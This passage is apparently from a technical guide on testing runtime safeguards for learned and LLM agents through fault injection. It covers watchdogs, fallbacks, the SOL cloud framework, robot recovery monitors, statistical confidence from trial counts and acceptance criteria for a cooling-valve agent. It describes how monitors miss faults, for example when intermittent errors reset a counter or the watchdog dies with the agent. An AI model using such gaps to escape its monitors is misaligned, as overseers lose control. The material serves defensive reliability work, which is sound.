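A language-model agent deals mostly with other software, so testers can inject faults where the two connect. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places interceptors between an agent and its tools, its model calls, its safety checks and the other agents it delegates work to, without changing the agent's own code. Whenever a fault takes effect, the injector writes the fault's type and location to a separate record, which testers can compare with the watchdog's reports. The injector imitates an endless loop by repeating one call with fixed inputs, which makes the loop clear without disturbing the rest of the model's work.

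*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault: a timeout, an unavailable tool, malformed output, a changed data format, a partial response, outdated context and contradictory evidence. A separate test replaces a correct result with a plausible wrong one. Like a drifting thermometer, this fault produces no error message. Stored random seeds determine the faults, so testers can repeat a run exactly and compare methods under the same conditions. The fault rate applies to each step, so longer tasks are harder. At 10% per step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault.

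How long a fault lasts also matters. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) includes permanent, transient and intermittent faults, in a mix based on incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A retry can fix a transient fault but only wastes time on a permanent one. An intermittent fault is a good test of a watchdog that counts consecutive errors, because every brief success resets the count. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) borrows a similar approach from chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix deliberately breaking parts of its own running service.

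### What to measure, and when to inject

Each run should produce several figures:

- Detection time runs from the moment the fault takes effect to the trip.
- Peak departure is the furthest the temperature gets from its target.
- Recovery time runs from the trip until the temperature is back in its normal range.
- A missed trip is one that never comes or comes too late for the fallback.
- Runs without an injected fault give the number of false trips.

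Testers should repeat the run with the safeguard switched off to see how much harm it prevents. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends reporting the comparison cautiously, as the highest plausible rate of harm with the safeguard on divided by the lowest plausible rate with it off.

The result can depend on when the fault is injected. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects wrong mission commands into a simulated car near decision points and the edges of restricted zones, to test whether the monitor responds while the car can still recover. For the valve, the tester can start the fault at each second of the 10-second control interval, and repeat this with the room above and below its target and the valve at either end of its range.

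Testing faults in combination reveals mistakes that testing them singly doesn't. In the earlier case, the agent stalls with the valve at 50% just as a jump in heat load moves the balance point to 80%. The timer takes 30 seconds, its check takes up to 1 second and the switch takes 2 seconds, by which time the room is almost 2 °C too warm. The fallback takes another 15 seconds to open the valve to 80%, and the temperature peaks at 2.4 °C above target.

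The cumulative-sum detector can prevent this if it checks the command in force every 10 seconds. At its first comparison after the jump, at most 10 seconds later, the valve is 36 points below the rule's position, which is enough for a trip, and the peak is then about 1.2 °C. If the software runs the detector only when a new command arrives, the detector stops running when the agent dies, and injecting either fault alone would not have revealed this.

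Recovery needs its own tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements by Vogel and colleagues in which a fault's effect changed over successive failures and also depended on the workload, configuration and timing. A final result of "passed" doesn't record these differences. Testers should therefore inject a second fault while the fallback is still correcting the first, and a third as soon as the agent regains control.

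### SOL: broken models and late predictions on a cloud server

SOL, Microsoft's framework for learned agents on cloud servers, provides some of the clearest measurements with safeguards on and off. Wang and colleagues separated the model from an action loop that takes a safe default action if no valid prediction arrives in time.

The model loop discards impossible readings before the model can learn from them. It also regularly checks whether the model has been accurate enough. If it hasn't, SOL intercepts the predictions and sends a default instead, such as the normal processor speed. The model keeps learning and can be used again once it passes the check.

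A *performance check* measures results regardless of the model's state. For the agent that lends out idle processor cores, this is how long customers' programs wait for a core. If they wait too long, the agent returns all the borrowed cores, and SOL halts the action loop until the problem is gone.

Every agent also needs a *clean-up function*, which stops the agent and restores the server's normal settings. An operator can call it at any time, even if the agent has crashed or hung. It works without stored information about what the agent was doing, and calling it twice does no harm.

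The first three rows of the table come from the agent that decides when to run processors above their normal speed. The last row comes from an agent that moves data between fast and slow memory.

| Condition | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Broken model that always picks the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| 30-second delay in the model loop | 36% more power | 3% more power |
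| 5% of readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss of performance |
| Workload that keeps changing, with fast-memory target | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

The broken model wasted so much power because the program it served was waiting for a disk and gained nothing from a faster processor. SOL's check compares the reward from running fast with the expected reward at normal speed, averaged over ten one-second rounds, so it can't respond at once. The agent also keeps trying random speeds while the default is in force. The delay and the random trials probably both contribute to the remaining 18%. The same broken model performed well with a data-storage program that always benefits from high speed, so a test with that program alone would have missed the fault.

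The injected 30-second delay began at the worst moment, just as the server finished a batch of work and became idle. An action loop that waited for the model kept the idle processors at high speed for the whole 30 seconds, while SOL's loop did so for at most 5 seconds.

The core-lending agent showed similar effects. When the agent waited for its model, a one-second delay injected as customers' demand rose made their slowest responses up to 30% slower. SOL's separate loops reduced this slowdown by up to a factor of three.

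The memory test used a difficult workload instead of an injected fault. A program repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and slept for 80, and the agent's target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. The performance check alone quickly corrected brief violations. But after about 800 seconds, the model stayed inaccurate for several rounds, and the performance check took minutes to restore the target. With the accuracy check also on, the agent used its cautious default and avoided that violation. A performance check catches faults from any cause, but only after they have done some harm, so adding an accuracy check helps.

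Each of these experiments used a single server. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that agents on different servers are independent, but their faults may not be. A bad software update could send thousands of core-lending agents to their fallback at once, and the programs using the borrowed cores would lose them on all those servers. SOL also runs in the same process as the agent, so one crash can stop the model, the action loop and the performance check together. The reported experiments don't include that fault. The clean-up function could deal with such a crash, but only if something outside the process calls it.

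### What false alarms cost

SOL's experiments measure how much the safeguards help when something goes wrong. Later work also measures how much harm a watchdog does when nothing is wrong. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of simulated robots every few steps and restarted them from the saved states 128,340 times. From the same state, a robot could either carry on or first perform a scripted recovery movement. They also calculated the overhead of a third response, stopping, resetting and trying again.

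Whether a robot could still succeed depended on the response available. Of 66 failed attempts by one robot policy, 14 contained a moment from which carrying on met the researchers' standard for a likely success. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. For a deliberately weakened policy with 87 failures, however, the script met the standard in 41, fewer than the 51 in which carrying on did.

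One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had stopped making progress. It detected 88% of one policy's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. Its threshold was set for 5% false alarms, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. When the response to an alarm was to stop and reset, any false-alarm rate above 1.01% made the monitor worse than having none. Another monitor, also set for 5%, raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful held-out runs.

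Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0–3.3%. The main reason is that the researchers counted each reset as a loss equal to ten typical successful attempts, while every failure in their data only wasted time. The progress monitor still caused a net loss when they counted a reset as just two attempts. The result shows why engineers should test a watchdog together with its fallback, but it doesn't carry over to systems where a missed failure breaks equipment or injures someone.

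### A robot that steers the wrong way

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex system with the same kind of fault at three levels of realism. The delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. The injected fault reversed the steering command, so the robot turned right when its controller commanded a left turn. The decision module tested the predicted result of each command, from 1 to 15 steps ahead, and had two fallbacks: a faster one, and a slower one that could recover from more states.

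The first level was an idealised simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis. The fault lasted from second 2 to second 5 of each run. In this simulation, the fault was the only difference between the main controller and the fallback. The second level, a simulator called Gazebo, added wheel slip and sensor noise. The third was the real robot. The table shows the largest departure from a curved path. One step is 0.05 seconds.

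| Prediction | Idealised simulation | Gazebo | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. The fallback recovered it in 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average, depending on the setup, and never took longer than 4.45 seconds. On the real robot, the same one-step prediction led to 27 violations in 48 interventions. More simulated runs would not have revealed the problem, because the simulation left out the relevant physics every time.

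Gazebo was much closer to reality but still underestimated the risk of violations. With a 10-step prediction and both fallbacks available, the robot stayed within 0.894 m in ten Gazebo runs on a winding path. On the real robot, the same configuration broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The violations occurred when the decision module switched directly to the faster fallback. There were no violations with a 15-step prediction, but the fallback takes over earlier.

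The real robot also had a false trip that lasted one control period. The navigation software had replanned the path, and the small jump between the old path and the new one looked like a sharp bend. To avoid this, the team estimated the bend from a longer stretch of path, though this can underestimate a real corner. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control interval.

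Finally, the researchers let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot along a city route, with a 12-step prediction. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one intervention per run, not counting some at the start and end that the team excluded. These runs alone are weak evidence that the protection works, because the network rarely needed it. The injected faults tested the protection much harder, but they only reversed the steering. The study did not inject a wrong position reading or a dead decision module.

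### What passing the tests shows

If a watchdog detects a fault with probability R, and the trials are independent, it detects the fault n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. For R = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 4.8%. A watchdog that detects fewer than 95% of such faults would therefore pass all 59 trials less than 5% of the time. Fifty-nine successes in 59 trials support a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The general formula, which Quality Digest calls the success run theorem, is

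n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence level. The number of trials rises quickly with the standard. According to *R-BED*, supporting a miss rate below 10%, 1% or 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 29, 299 or 2,995 trials without a miss.

A single miss considerably raises the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned policies, calculates that supporting a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 306 with ten. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance. A watchdog that detects exactly 95% of faults has a 4.8% chance of passing a 59-trial test, but if the tester repeats the whole test up to ten times and reports only a passing result, the chance rises to 39%.

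The trials must also differ from each other. Running one simulation 59 times with the same settings counts as a single trial. For the valve, the starting temperature, valve position, heat load and moment of injection should vary as they do in operation.

The result applies only to the tested faults. If a tester divides 59 trials among nine kinds of fault, each gets six or seven, and six trials without a miss support a detection rate of only 61%. Testing all nine to the 95% standard takes 9 × 59 = 531 trials. Even then, a fault that nobody thought of may behave differently. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for particle detectors, makes the same point about its own injected faults. The system's hand-written rules caught the faults they were written for and almost nothing else. A machine-learning layer caught some of the others, but no test can measure its success on faults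 that nobody modelled.

A test for false trips should bound their hourly rate. If false trips occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the probability of none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n hours without a false trip give an upper bound of about 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. Thirty days (720 hours) without a false trip therefore only rule out a rate above one every ten days. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, as in the tables of *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*. Only hours with a healthy agent in charge count, and a summer without false trips is weak evidence about the rate in winter.

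This kind of test takes too long to support very low false-trip rates. Supporting a claim of fewer than one false trip in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years.

### Repeating the tests in service

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains why a passed test becomes weaker evidence over time that the system works. Some failures stay hidden until somebody needs the safety system or tests it, and the probability that one has occurred keeps growing between tests.

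Suppose the switch that disconnects the agent fails unnoticed once in 20 years on average. If a yearly test finds every such failure, each one stays hidden for half a year on average, so the switch is out of order about 2.5% of the time. The same test done monthly reduces this to about 0.2%. But if the monthly test detects only 80% of the possible failures, the rest stay hidden, and over ten years the switch is out of order about 5% of the time, twice as much as with the thorough yearly test.

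Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective* explains that a test that only checks that a valve moves does not show whether it closes tightly or moves fast enough. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook chapter, says that tests must cover the whole system, from the sensors through the logic to the final moving parts and the alarms. For the cooling valve, a test that only sends a trip signal to the switch would not check the thermometer, the timer, the detectors or the call to the operator.

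### Acceptance criteria for the valve

The criteria below use the settings from the fault table. Each run starts with the room within 0.5 °C of its target. A trip that comes later than its calculated time counts as a miss.

| Measure | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trips | None in 59 varied trials of each fault | 531 simulated trials |
| Detection time | No longer than in the fault table | Every simulated and hardware trial |
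| Peak departure | At most 1.8 °C | Every simulated and hardware trial, including pairs of faults |
| Recovery time | Back within 0.5 °C of target within 3 minutes of the trip, if the thermometer works | Every simulated and hardware trial |
| False trips | None in 90 days | Watchdog running without authority |
| Dead watchdog | Fallback connected within 5 seconds | Ten hardware trials, with the agent in charge |
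| Return to the agent | Not before 10 minutes, and not at all after a third trip within an hour | Simulation and one hardware trial |
| Tests in service | A dead agent every month and all nine faults every year | Written record of each test |

The 1.8 °C limit leaves a margin of 0.2 °C for differences between the simulated room and the real one. If the hardware trials show larger differences, the designer should correct the simulation and rerun all 531 trials. Ninety days without a false trip support a false-trip rate of at most one a month. If the thermometer is faulty, the fallback can only stop the drift, so an operator has to bring the room back to its target.

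The nine faults can be paired in 36 ways, and this design will fail with at least one pair. If the thermometer drifts and the watchdog is dead, the switch connects the fallback, which follows the false reading and lets the room cool past its limit. A second thermometer with its own alarm would protect against this pair. Without one, the person responsible for the room should accept this risk in writing before the agent takes control.
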